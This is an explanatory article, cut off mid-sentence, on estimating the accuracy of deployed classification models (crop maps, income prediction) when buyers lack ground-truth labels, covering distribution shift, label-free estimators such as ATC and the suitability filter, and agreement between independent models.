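# Validating deployed AI systems when neither vendor nor buyer holds ground truth

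## What it means to validate a model without ground truth

Validating a model means finding out how often its outputs are right in the setting where people will rely on them. The usual method is to compare the model's answers on a set of cases with the correct answers, which practitioners call ground truth, and count the matches.

Many buyers of AI systems have no ground truth. A ministry of agriculture may buy a crop map made from satellite images because it has no field records. A welfare office may buy a model that predicts household income because most applicants have no payslips. In both cases, the missing records are also what the buyer would normally use to check the model.

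### Vendor, buyer and the missing answers

The vendor builds and tests the model, and the buyer uses it, often somewhere else. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Suitability Filter* between a "model provider" and a "model user", and note that one organisation can be both, as when an agency trains a model on one province and runs it in another. The deployment region is the place and population in which the buyer will use the model.

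A vendor usually tests its finished model on labelled data held back from training and reports the score. But the score depends on where the labelled data come from. *SustainBench* (2021), a collection of test datasets for development problems, reports that agriculture departments in North America and Europe make crop maps every year from farm surveys and satellite imagery, while mappers in the Global South work with sparse labels, small irregular fields and several crops growing on one plot. So a vendor of crop maps will tend to test its model in regions that have farm surveys.

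In *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model*, Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues (2026) tested a crop model from Prithvi, a family of satellite-image models from NASA and IBM. Its developers had tuned it on about 5,000 samples from the United States. Kolluru and colleagues ran it unchanged on 37 scenes in 12 countries and compared its output with the official or regional crop map for each. On average, it labelled 65% of the pixels correctly in the United States, 55% in South America, 46% in Canada and 40% in Europe. Part of the decline between continents may come from the timing of the images rather than distance. At eight sites the team changed only the image dates, and accuracy fell at all eight when the dates missed the local growing season. Whatever the cause, a European buyer who relied on the American figure would have greatly overestimated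 the model's accuracy.

A test score can also fail to carry over within the same country. Workado, a US company, advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, cited independent testing that found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, and alleged that Workado had trained or tuned the model only for academic writing.

Buyers often can't collect their own correct answers, sometimes because the records don't exist. Thirty-five countries held no census in the round that ran from 2015 to 2024, and the share of the world's population covered by censuses fell from 93% to 85%, according to an evaluation by the United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA, 2026). The evaluation points to COVID-19, lack of money and growing fragility as causes. Nigeria last held a census in 2006, and its planners work from projections (allAfrica, *Nigeria Hits 20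 Years Without Census*, 2026). Informal work seldom leaves a payslip or other document that a welfare office could check, and nearly nine in ten workers in sub-Saharan Africa are in informal employment, according to an International Labour Organization figure cited in *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply* (Lennon, 2026).

Collecting new data costs money and can be dangerous. For *HarvestNet* (2023), a dataset for detecting farming activity from the piles of crops that farmers leave to dry, teams of six spent about a month in early 2023 gathering 2,296 data points in the Ethiopian regions of Tigray and Amhara. They described the security situation as "precarious and frightening", and many people distrusted the purpose of the data because the piles were their livelihood. Meanwhile, the International Food Policy Research Institute's *When crises disappear from view* (2026)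 reports that funding cuts and declining survey coverage have opened major gaps in food security data, including in Somalia and Nigeria. It argues that AI and remote sensing can fill some of the gaps but cannot replace data from the ground.

Some outcomes arrive late or never. A court that uses a model to predict reoffending has to wait years to see whether the prediction was right, and for some defendants it will never find out. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail, where judges know every defendant's criminal history but observe reoffending only among those they release. Likewise, a lender never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. Outcomes that exist only for the people an earlier decision let through are called selective labels.

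### The basic measures, on 1,000 invented plots

Even where someone collects answers, they are rarely perfect. *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* (2024), a paper on map checking, calls ground truth "a mythical entity" and suggests, from the studies it reviews, that errors in the datasets used in its place could often reach 30%. A more careful term for such an answer is a reference label, which is the best available approximation of the ground truth for one case, whether from a field visit, an interview, a record or an expert reading an image.

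The measures of accuracy are easiest to understand through a small example with made-up true answers. Suppose a ministry wants to find sesame, which few farmers in its region grow. Of 1,000 plots, 20 are sesame, and the model flags 30 plots as sesame.

| | Truly sesame | Truly something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as sesame | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 962 | 970 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

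Overall accuracy is the share of all cases that the model gets right, which in the table is 12 plus 962 out of 1,000, or 97.4%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, here 12 out of 30, or 40%. Recall is the share of truly positive cases that the model flags, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. Map makers call precision "user's accuracy", because it is how often someone using the map would find a flagged plot to be correctly labelled, and they call recall "producer's accuracy". One minus precision is commission error (60% here), and one minus recall is omission error (40%). F1 combines precision and recall in a single figure. It equals twice the true positives divided by the sum of twice the true positives, the false positives and the false negatives, which here is 24/50, or 0.48.

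When the positive class is rare, overall accuracy mostly reflects how rare it is. A model that never flags anything would be right about all 980 plots without sesame and wrong about the 20 with it. Its overall accuracy would be 98%, slightly better than that of the model that found 12 of the 20, but its recall would be zero and its precision would be undefined because it flags no plots.

Overall accuracy has misled people about forecasts of rare events since at least 1884, when J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of 2,803 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado". *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) gives the counts. Finley's forecasts were right 96.6% of the time, but two months later G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. Finley forecast 100 tornadoes, of which 28 occurred, and 51 occurred in all. His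 precision was therefore 28% and his recall 55%, which were respectable for 1884 but could not be seen from the overall accuracy.

The table also shows how selective labels limit a check. If the ministry sends inspectors only to the 30 flagged plots, it learns just the top row. It can then calculate precision but not recall, because the 8 missed plots are among the 970 that nobody visited. Similarly, a lender that studies only its approved loans can see how many went bad, but not how many good borrowers it refused.

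Most models also attach a confidence score to each answer, usually between 0 and 1, that is supposed to express how likely the answer is to be right. Calibration is how well these scores match the model's accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of its answers with confidence 0.8 are right. The usual summary measure is expected calibration error. To compute it, the analyst sorts the cases into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases.

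Rare classes distort this figure too. Suppose the model gives confidence 0.99 to each of the 970 unflagged plots and 0.85 to each of the 30 flagged ones. It is right on 99.2% of the first group, a gap of 0.002, and on 40% of the second, a gap of 0.45. Weighted by group size, the calibration error is only about 0.015, even though the model's confidence on flagged plots is more than double its accuracy on them.

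Calibration is also specific to the data on which it was measured. Pouget and colleagues point out that nobody can guarantee it will hold on the user's data without specific assumptions about how that data differs from the vendor's. Kolluru and colleagues tested the same model on the same land in Kearney, Nebraska, and measured a calibration error of 0.004 with images from the growing season and 0.401 with images from outside it.

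### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to test a model and the data it receives in use. Statisticians classify it by what changes and what stays the same. X stands for what the model receives (for a crop map, a plot's appearance from space over a season), and Y stands for the correct answer.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the probability of each correct answer for a given input, P(Y|X), stays the same. For example, suppose a crop model is right on 95% of large plots and 75% of small ones. If 90% of the plots in the vendor's test set are large, the vendor will report 93% accuracy. In a region where 80% of plots are small, the same model will score 79%, even though its accuracy on each kind of plot is unchanged. A similar effect, probably mixed with other changes, appears in *From Time-series Generation,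 Model Selection to Transfer Learning* (2025), a comparison of crop-mapping methods. Its models kept high accuracy when moved within the American Corn-Soybean Belt, lost some in a different climate zone, and lost more on another continent with smaller farms and more varied land use.

Label shift is a change in how common each correct answer is, while cases of each kind still look the same (P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays fixed). Test sets are often balanced on purpose. *HarvestNet* has roughly as many positive as negative examples. If the sesame vendor tested on 500 sesame plots and 500 others, with the same 60% recall and false alarm rate as in the table, the model would flag 300 sesame plots and about 9 others, and the vendor could truthfully advertise a precision of 97%. The model would recognise sesame equally well in the ministry's region, but precision there is 40% because only 2% of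 plots are sesame, which leaves far more other plots for it to flag by mistake.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), meaning that the same input now has a different correct answer. A field that turns green in June and browns in September might be maize in the vendor's region and sorghum in the buyer's, and a model trained in the vendor's region will still label it maize. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), a study of methods for estimating how common a class is, calls this the hardest type of shift and reports no method designed to counter it. It is hard partly because the images may look the same as before, so unlabelled data may give no warning. Selective labels can also make concept shift appear where there is none, as *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) notes. If a lender sees repayment only among approved applicants, the link between income and repayment in its files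 can differ from the link in the whole population, even though nobody's behaviour has changed.

Some shifts fit none of the three definitions. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) puts these in a fourth category, "other shift", and a move between farming systems may well belong there. *Invariant Features for Global Crop Type Classification* (2025), whose test countries have little intercropping (growing two or more crops together on one field), warns that the practice is common in sub-Saharan Africa and parts of South Asia. It adds that farm inputs, crop varieties and irrigation can all alter what a satellite records. A buyer in Malawi who takes on a model tested in Iowa should expect a different mix of plots, different shares of each crop, and some fields where maize grows alongside other crops, so that the label "maize" is incomplete.

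### Three questions a buyer may be asking

"Is the model accurate?" can mean at least three things, and a check that settles one may leave the others open.

The buyer may want to know the average accuracy in the deployment region. A ministry that needs only a national total for sesame can tolerate many misclassified plots if it knows roughly how many there are and whether they push the total up or down. In the invented example, the model flags 30 plots where 20 exist, so a raw count overstates the crop by half. A ministry that knows the model's precision and recall can correct the count.

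Or the buyer may need to know where the errors fall. Suppose 10 of the 20 sesame plots are in a northern district and 10 in a southern one, and all 8 that the model misses are in the south. Recall is still 60% overall, but it is 100% in the north and 20% in the south, and a subsidy based on the map would miss most of the southern growers. Overall accuracy can even put two regions in the wrong order. Kolluru and colleagues found higher overall accuracy in Canada (46%) than in Europe (40%), but when they averaged F1 across classes with equal weight, Canada scored 0.16 and Europe 0.25. A few land-cover types dominate the Canadian scenes, and the model mostly got those right but missed the minor crops, so overall accuracy would mislead a buyer interested in minor crops.

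Lastly, someone may want to know whether one particular decision is right. A household that the income model has just ruled out of a benefit cares about this question, and a regional average does not answer it. Research also treats datasets and individual cases separately. The method that Pouget and colleagues propose returns one verdict for a whole dataset, either "suitable" or "inconclusive", while selective classification is meant to pick out individual cases that the model has probably got wrong. Good calibration would help only by giving accurate odds. If the model reported a confidence of 0.4 on each of the 30 flagged plots, it would be perfectly calibrated on them, but the ministry still could not tell which 12 were sesame. Settling any one of them takes a reference label for that plot, which usually means a visit, or some way for the farmer to provide evidence.

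## What can be inferred from unlabelled data and the model's own confidence

A buyer without ground truth usually still has plenty of data. The ministry can run the crop model on every field in the country and record each predicted label and its confidence score, and the vendor can share its labelled test set. Label-free estimation uses these data to estimate the model's accuracy in the deployment region without new reference labels. Some methods have produced estimates within a few percentage points of the true accuracy on test data. All of them assume something about how the deployment region differs from the vendor's site, and unlabelled data cannot confirm that assumption.

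### Three regions with identical images

Suppose a model labels a pixel "crop" if it is green in midseason and "other" otherwise. At the vendor's site, 20% of pixels are green. Field visits there show that 90% of the green pixels and 5% of the rest are crop, so the model is right on 94% of pixels (0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.95). In the deployment region, 40% of pixels are green. The buyer can see this from the images but has made no field visits.

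Under covariate shift, a green pixel is as likely to be crop as it was at the vendor's site, but the region has more green pixels. Accuracy is then 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.95, or 93%.

Under label shift, crop looks the same as before but covers more of the land. At the vendor's site, 82% of crop pixels are green, compared with 2.6% of other pixels. For 40% of the region to be green, crop must cover 47% of it. The model is right on 82% of that crop and 97.4% of everything else, so its overall accuracy is 90%.

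But much of the green may be wetland grass, which the vendor's site did not have. Such a change in what green pixels represent is concept shift. If only 30% of green pixels are crop, and the other pixels are as before, accuracy is 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.95, or 69%.

| | Covariate shift | Label shift | Wetland grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels that are green (visible to the buyer) | 40% | 40% | 40% |
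| Green pixels that are crop (the model's precision) | 90% | 97% | 30% |
| Other pixels that are crop | 5% | 14% | 5% |
| True share of land under crop | 39% | 47% | 15% |
| Recall | 92% | 82% | 80% |
| Accuracy | 93% | 90% | 69% |

The buyer's unlabelled data and the model's labels and confidence scores are the same in all three columns. Any formula that uses only these and the vendor's data must therefore give the same accuracy for all three regions, so it will be wrong for at least two of them.

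Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove the general version in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Their Proposition 1 assumes perfect knowledge of the vendor's distribution of inputs and labels, and of the distribution of inputs in the deployment region. It states that, without further assumptions, accuracy in the deployment region is identifiable (only one value is consistent with that knowledge) if and only if the knowledge is consistent with only one P(Y|X) there, the relation between inputs and correct answers.

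One direction of the proof is easy, since anyone who knows P(Y|X) and the inputs can calculate any model's error. For the other direction, suppose two different relations both fit the evidence. Then somebody can build a model that errs more under the first relation than the second. It answers "other" wherever the first makes crop more likely than the second does, and "crop" wherever the first makes crop less likely. The evidence cannot distinguish the two relations, so it cannot determine that model's accuracy. The result is about models in general, so a particular model could happen to score the same under both relations, but the buyer would have no way of knowing that it did.

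It follows (Corollary 1) that no single method of estimating accuracy can work for every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with a population of two overlapping bell curves, one for each class, whose proportions differ between the vendor's data and the buyer's. The formula that gives the correct error under covariate shift gives the wrong error under label shift, and vice versa.

Collecting more images does not help, because the proposition already allows for unlimited unlabelled data. An exact match between the region's images and the vendor's would not be reassuring either. As Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) point out in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, a method that uses only inputs would then report no change in performance, whatever the true labels were.

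Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out an assumption. If 90% of the region were green, label shift alone could not explain it, because even a region that was all crop would be only 82% green. At 40%, covariate shift, label shift and wetland grass all remain possible explanations. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026), a paper on training classifiers without labels, treats the type of shift as generally hard or impossible to identify from unlabelled data.

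The same obstacle affects guarantees about individual answers. A prediction set is a list of possible answers, such as "maize or sorghum", built to contain the right one at a stated rate. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that nobody can guarantee that rate for every class and keep the sets short enough to be useful without assumptions that restrict P(Y|X) in the deployment region.

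### Four estimates from one set of scores

Most practical methods start from the model's confidence. As an invented example, suppose the vendor has 1,000 labelled plots, the buyer has 1,000 unlabelled ones, and the model gives only four levels of confidence.

| Model's confidence | Vendor's plots | Share of them labelled correctly | Buyer's plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 90% | 400 |
| 0.85 | 200 | 75% | 250 |
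| 0.75 | 150 | 60% | 200 |
| 0.65 | 50 | 40% | 150 |

The model is right on 800 of the vendor's plots, or 80%. It is overconfident at every level, as neural networks often are, and less confident on the buyer's plots than on the vendor's.

**Average confidence** takes the model's scores at face value. If c(x) is the confidence on case x and the buyer has n cases, then

estimated accuracy = (1/n) × Σ c(x), summed over the buyer's cases.

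The estimated accuracy here is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.65, or 84%. This is higher than the accuracy the vendor measured on its own data, even though the buyer's plots look harder. The method is correct only if the model is calibrated on the buyer's data. Vendors can reduce overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. But they choose the constant using their own labelled data, so it may not suit the buyer's.

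**Difference of confidences** uses only the change in confidence:

estimated accuracy = vendor's accuracy − (average confidence on vendor's cases − average confidence on buyer's cases).

The model's average confidence on the vendor's plots is 88.5% and its accuracy there is 84%, so it is overconfident by 4.5 points. Subtracting this from its average confidence of 80% on the buyer's plots gives an estimated accuracy of 75.5%. This corrects for the overconfidence that the vendor could measure. It assumes that accuracy falls by one point for each point that confidence falls.

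**Importance weighting** reuses the vendor's labelled cases but counts each one more or less heavily, so that together they resemble the buyer's. Under covariate shift the weight is w(x) = P_buyer(x) / P_vendor(x), and

estimated accuracy = average over vendor's cases of w(x) × (1 if the model is right on x, 0 if not).

Estimating these ratios for whole images is hard, so one version of the method uses only the model's confidence. In the table, the weight is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, for the top confidence level and 0.15/0.05, or 3, for the bottom one. The estimate is 0.4 × 90% + 0.25 × 75% + 0.2 × 60% + 0.15 × 40%, or 73%. The 50 vendor plots at the bottom level now stand for 150 of the buyer's, so a few labelling mistakes among them would change the estimate considerably. Weighting can't correct for kinds of plot that the buyer has but the vendor never labelled.

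Under label shift, the weights are instead P_buyer(y) / P_vendor(y), where y is the correct answer. The analyst estimates the buyer's class shares from the distribution of the model's outputs. In the green-pixel example, input weights of 2 for green and 0.75 for the rest give 93%, while label weights of about 2.15 for crop and 0.68 for other land give 90%. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, but the buyer has to decide which kind of shift it faces.

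**Average thresholded confidence**, or ATC, is the method that Garg and colleagues proposed. It has two steps:

1. On the vendor's labelled cases, find the threshold t for which the share of cases with confidence above t equals the model's accuracy.
2. On the buyer's cases, report the share with confidence above t as the estimated accuracy.

The model is right on 80% of the vendor's plots, and 80% of them have a confidence of 0.85 or more, so ATC can use any threshold between 0.75 and 0.85. The model's confidence is above the threshold on 650 of the buyer's plots, or 65%, so ATC estimates its accuracy there at 65%.

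ATC's estimate is accurate when the model gets as many plots wrong above the threshold as it gets right below it. The threshold is chosen so that this holds on the vendor's data, where the model is wrong on 110 of the 800 plots above it and right on 110 of the 200 below it. If each confidence level had the same accuracy on the buyer's plots as on the vendor's, as importance weighting assumes, the model would be wrong on about 103 of the buyer's plots above the threshold and right on about 180 below it, and ATC's estimate would be about 8 points too low.

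The four methods give estimates of 84%, 75.5%, 73% and 65% from the same data. The spread shows how much the estimate depends on each method's assumptions, but it isn't a confidence interval, and the true figure could lie outside it.

### How close the estimates came on test data

Researchers test these methods on shifted datasets whose labels they hide from the estimator and then use to check it. Garg and colleagues did this in 2022 with images and text, and reported the average gap between estimated and true accuracy in percentage points. On FMoW-WILDS, a collection of satellite images sorted by land use, raw average confidence was off by 33.5 points, and by 12.8 after temperature scaling. Difference of confidences and importance weighting were off by 4 to 6 points, and ATC by about 3.

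These estimates were much less accurate when the new data contained subtypes that were missing from the training data. For the four BREEDS datasets, the experimenters trained a model on some subtypes of each class and tested it on others. The version of ATC that scores confidence by entropy (how spread out the model's probabilities are) had average errors of 6.6 to 18.3 points across the datasets after temperature scaling. The version that uses the highest probability was off by as much as 20.1 points, and average confidence was off by 22 to 30 points after scaling. A crop model moved to a country with unfamiliar varieties and field layouts may be closer to this test than to the satellite one, because its "maize" class would include a subtype missing from the vendor's data.

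Later experiments raise doubts about whether the ranking of methods is stable. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, reran the older estimators on 18 sets of shifted images, using models saved at different points in training. ATC's average error was about 8.5 points, against 12.3 for average confidence. ATC did well again on the satellite images, with errors of 2.3 to 2.6 points, though the error for average confidence was now only 4. On handwritten digits, average confidence did better than ATC, the reverse of the earlier result. Garg and colleagues had found errors of 2.4 to 3.5 points for ATC and 14.8 for average confidence after scaling, while Li, Zhao and colleagues found 10.3 to 13.8 for ATC and 2.0 for average confidence. A buyer who picked a method by its record on one benchmark could easily pick the wrong one.

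Satellite models' confidence may also hardly change when conditions get worse. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image encoders, large pretrained networks that turn an image into numbers for a small classifier to use, on satellite and aerial images with simulated clouds and other disturbances. On two datasets of ordinary colour images, encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial data had an average calibration error of 0.023 on clean images and 0.44 under heavy cloud. For general-purpose encoders, the error rose from 0.024 to 0.25. At the worst cloud level, mean accuracy fell to 15%, but a rule that withheld low-confidence answers would still have let nearly all answers through.

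As with the out-of-season images of Kearney, good calibration on one set of images did not carry over to another. This happened even though clouds change the image and not the land, so this was meant to be covariate shift, the case in which confidence should be most useful. Neither temperature scaling nor averaging several models fixed the calibration. Lehmann and colleagues also reviewed 152 papers presenting satellite foundation models and found none that reported a measure of calibration, so a buyer who wants to rely on confidence will probably have to ask the vendor for one.

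Average confidence also tends to overestimate accuracy, which favours the vendor. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*. The error rate implied by average confidence is the distance between the model's probabilities and its own final answers, which in effect treats those answers as correct. If a model confidently mislabels wetland grass as "crop", its probabilities are close to its answers, so the implied error is small.

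### The suitability filter

Often a buyer doesn't need an accuracy figure so much as an answer to a narrower question: is the model roughly as good here as it was in the vendor's test? The suitability filter that Pouget and colleagues introduced is a statistical test for this. It works as follows:

1. The vendor sets aside some labelled cases that it used neither to train nor to test the model.
2. For each case, it computes 12 signals from the model's output. They include the highest probability, the entropy, and the gap between the two leading answers.
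3. It fits a logistic regression that predicts from these signals whether the model is right. This is the correctness predictor, and it gives each case a probability between 0 and 1.
4. It runs the predictor on the vendor's test set and on the buyer's unlabelled data, and averages the probabilities in each. The two averages are estimates of accuracy.
5. It applies a non-inferiority test to the averages, with a margin m that states how large a drop the buyer will accept.

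A non-inferiority test assumes that the model is worse by more than the margin unless there is enough evidence against it, whereas most statistical tests assume no difference. At the 5% significance level that Pouget and colleagues used, the filter returns "suitable" if a model worse by exactly the margin would produce data at least this favourable less than 5% of the time. Otherwise it returns "inconclusive", which may mean that the model is worse or that there were too few cases to tell.

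For example, suppose the margin is 3 points and the average probability is 94% on the vendor's test set and 93% on the buyer's data. Suppose also that the probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.1 in both. With 1,000 cases on each side, the standard error of the difference is about 0.0045. The 1-point drop is 2 points less than the margin, a gap of about 4.5 standard errors, so the verdict is "suitable". With 50 cases on each side, the standard error is 0.02, so the same gap is only one standard error and the verdict is "inconclusive".

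Pouget and colleagues ran nearly 29,000 experiments on the satellite images of FMoW-WILDS, with the margin set at zero. In about 8,400 of them, the model was at least 3 points less accurate on the user's data than on the test data. The filter never returned "suitable" in those cases, though it did in a few where the drop was smaller. When the model was more than 3 points better on the user's data, the filter approved it over 80% of the time, and above 6 points it always did.

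This is a good record, but the 29,000 experiments are not fully independent. They combine 46 slices of one image dataset, each standing in for a user's data, with 210 ways of splitting the vendor's data and three training runs of the model. In effect, they test the filter on 46 "buyers" whose images share a single source.

The filter's guarantee also depends on calibration. The correctness predictor learns from the vendor's data, and its average has to match the true accuracy on the buyer's data as well. Let Δ_test be the amount by which the predictor overstates accuracy on the vendor's test set, and Δ_user the amount on the buyer's data. Pouget and colleagues show that the test keeps its promised error rate if the vendor replaces the margin m with

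m′ = m + Δ_test − Δ_user.

Finding Δ_user requires labels from the buyer's side, and the paper suggests collecting a small labelled sample periodically. Its experiments leave the margin uncorrected because such a sample may be unavailable or unrepresentative. The paper states that no guarantee holds without the calibration condition.

Suppose, in the wetland example, that the predictor gives 94% on the vendor's pixels and 93% on the buyer's, which would be right under covariate shift. With a margin of 3 points and enough data, the filter approves the model, although its true accuracy is 69%. If a labelled sample revealed the 24-point gap between predicted and true accuracy, the correction would change the margin from 3 to −21. The model would then pass only if its predicted accuracy were at least 21 points higher in the deployment region than at the vendor's site. That is impossible when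 the vendor's figure is 94%, so the filter would return "inconclusive".

Pouget and colleagues limit the method to covariate shift and average accuracy. They also assume that vendor and user both supply representative data in good faith, which a contract may need to require. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) also proposes an alarm instead of an accuracy figure, based on disagreement between models.

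### What the newer methods assume

Research since 2022 has improved the estimates by using more of the model's output and by bringing in information from elsewhere. Both approaches still require an assumption, but the second can change what the buyer has to assume.

Older methods correct a model's confidence by the same amount for every class, although the model may be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) fits a separate correction for each class and combines several confidence scores. This allows its tool, MOVAL, to estimate precision, recall and F1 as well as accuracy. The paper tests MOVAL in 6,572 settings, covering photographs and medical images.

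In the classification tasks, MOVAL's average error for overall accuracy was 3.1 points, against 4.9 for the best earlier method. Its error was 14.8 points for F1, 15.8 for recall and 24.1 for precision. These were all improvements, but an error of 24 points is too large for most decisions, and the sesame ministry would care more about precision than about overall accuracy. The MOVAL team recommends confirming precision with a modest labelled sample if the positive class is very rare or its share differs between the two places. The tool also works best when the buyer's cases come from similar regions and populations to the vendor's, a condition that a crop map sold abroad often won't meet.

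Another group of methods uses the model's predictions as a whole. A model that has stopped working in a new place often puts nearly everything in a few classes. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, compared 12 measures and found that those combining confidence with an even spread of predictions across classes tracked true accuracy best. Their preferred measure is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of the table of predicted probabilities, which is large when predictions are confident and spread over many classes. It remained reliable under moderate class imbalance but became less reliable when imbalance was severe. That is a drawback for the sesame ministry, because a perfect map of its region would put 98% of plots in one class.

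Zang and colleagues use the class shares in the vendor's data instead. They use optimal transport to calculate how much probability would have to move for the model's outputs to match those shares, and take the result as the error rate. Suppose the green-pixel model reports a crop probability of 0.90 on green pixels and 0.05 on the rest. Crop covers 22% of the vendor's site, but the model labels 40% of the buyer's region as crop, so the method has to reassign 18% of pixels from confident "crop" to "other". It estimates an error of about 21%, hence an accuracy of 79%. This would be a useful warning if the region were wetland. But the method assumes that class shares have not changed, and they have changed in all three regions. It estimates 79% accuracy for each, while the true figures are 93%, 90% and 69%.

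Their analysis also shows, without this assumption, that a model's error rate is at least the gap between the class shares it predicts and the true ones. The buyer can't work out this minimum from the images alone and needs an outside source for the true shares. If such a source showed that crop covers 15% of the region, and the map showed 40%, at least 25% of pixels would have to be wrong.

Chen and colleagues use a weaker assumption, "sparse joint shift", which lets the labels and a few input features change together. The remaining features must keep the same distribution for any given label and values of those few features. In their example, customer departures rise in some US states and fall in others, while departing customers within each state behave as before. The crop equivalent would be a region where maize has become more common on small farms and less common on large ones. The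 method can recover the change from unlabelled data if the unchanged features differ enough between classes. In tests, it cut the error of performance estimates by up to 66%. It covers label shift and some forms of covariate shift, without requiring the buyer to choose between them. It does not cover the wetland grass case, because the appearance of land without crops has changed there.

Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Evaluate*, replace the written assumption with training data. They measure the accuracy of many reference models on many shifted datasets and train an evaluator to predict accuracy from the size and type of shift. The evaluator can then estimate a new model's accuracy on unlabelled data. Its image examples are photographs edited to change, for instance, the light, background or weather while keeping the correct label. It has therefore learned about shifts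 that leave the right answer unchanged, and a buyer has to assume that its own shift is of that kind.

The 2026 team that reran the older estimators also proposed its own, called FRAP, which uses an outside foundation model, a general image model trained on very broad data. FRAP adjusts the outside model's confidence to a comparable scale, blends its predictions with those of the model being tested, and measures how far the tested model agrees with the blend. It then applies a threshold as ATC does. FRAP's average error over the 18 test sets was 6.5 points, against 8.5 for ATC, though ATC did better on the satellite images. When the team replaced the outside model with random numbers, the average error rose only to 8.1 points, so much of the method's accuracy must come from the tested model's own scores and the threshold.

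Still, Proposition 1 assumes that the buyer has only the vendor's data and unlabelled inputs, and an outside model can bring in more than that. One that had learned to tell wetland grass from crops would add information about P(Y|X), which reprocessing the same scores cannot do, and could distinguish the 69% region from the other two. But the buyer would then need some reason to believe that the outside model is right about this region, which is the original problem applied to a different model.

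Information about how the data were produced can help too. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. If recorded activity falls, listeners may really be less active, and so more likely to leave, or a failed database join may have filled their activity with zeros, leaving them no more likely to leave than before. The team simulated both cases and compared importance weighting with assuming that the model's F1 had not changed. When listeners' behaviour changed, the error in estimated F1 was 0.01 with importance weighting and 0.12 with the assumption of no change. When the join failed, the errors were 0.16 and 0.09, so importance weighting made the estimate worse. The team's own method uses logs from the data pipeline, which can distinguish the two causes.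 Similarly, a welfare office whose income model suddenly receives more households with no recorded assets should find out whether anyone changed the form before reweighting the data.

### Reporting a range

A buyer who has only unlabelled data can report a range for accuracy instead of relying on one assumption. The buyer decides how far the relation between inputs and answers could plausibly have moved, and calculates accuracy at both extremes. Suppose agronomists who know the region think that between 70% and 95% of green pixels are crop, and between 2% and 15% of the others. Accuracy then lies between 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.85 = 79% and 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.98 = 97%. If they can't rule out wetland grass and lower the 70% to 30%, the range becomes 63% to 97%.

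The range is only as reliable as the agronomists' judgement, but it makes their assumption visible so that people who know the land can dispute it. It also shows where labels would be most useful. In the wider range, uncertainty about the green pixels accounts for 26 of the 34 points, even though they make up less than half of the region. More images would not reduce that uncertainty, but visits to a random sample of green pixels would.

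## Agreement between independent models

Most of the methods so far use a single model's output. A buyer who can run several models on the same cases can also count how often they agree, which needs no labels. If the models make mistakes independently, their agreement rates determine how accurate each one is. In practice, models often make the same mistakes, so a buyer can't tell from a high agreement rate alone whether the shared answers are right.

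### Accuracy from three agreement rates

Suppose three models label every plot in a region as "crop" or "other". Model i is right with probability a_i, which is the same for plots that are crop and plots that aren't. Suppose also that errors are independent, so a mistake by one model on a plot makes a mistake by another no more or less likely. Two models agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

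c = a_i a_j + (1 − a_i)(1 − a_j).

Doubling this, subtracting 1 and factorising gives

2c − 1 = (2a_i − 1)(2a_j − 1).

The term 2a − 1, written x below, is 0 for a model that guesses by coin toss and 1 for a perfect model. Three models form three pairs, which give three equations in three unknowns.

Suppose models 1 and 2 agree on 74% of plots, models 1 and 3 on 66%, and models 2 and 3 on 62%. If xᵢ is twice model i's accuracy minus 1, then x₁x₂ = 0.48, x₁x₃ = 0.32 and x₂x₃ = 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives x₁² = 0.64, so x₁ = 0.8 and model 1 is 90% accurate. The same steps give 80% for model 2 and 70% for model 3. Two models would not be enough, because 74% agreement fits accuracies of 90% and 80% but also about 85% for both.

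Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same three agreement rates. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) resolves this ambiguity by assuming that most of the models do better than chance. That is usually reasonable, but independence is a much stronger assumption. Suppose models 1 and 2 are copies of a model that is 70% accurate, and model 3 is an independent model with the same accuracy. The copies agree on 100% of plots, and each agrees with model 3 on 58%. The equations then give 100% accuracy for both copies and 58% for model 3. The buyer would choose the duplicated model and reject an equally good one.

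Partial overlap biases the result in the same direction. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, they are both wrong on a share of cases equal to

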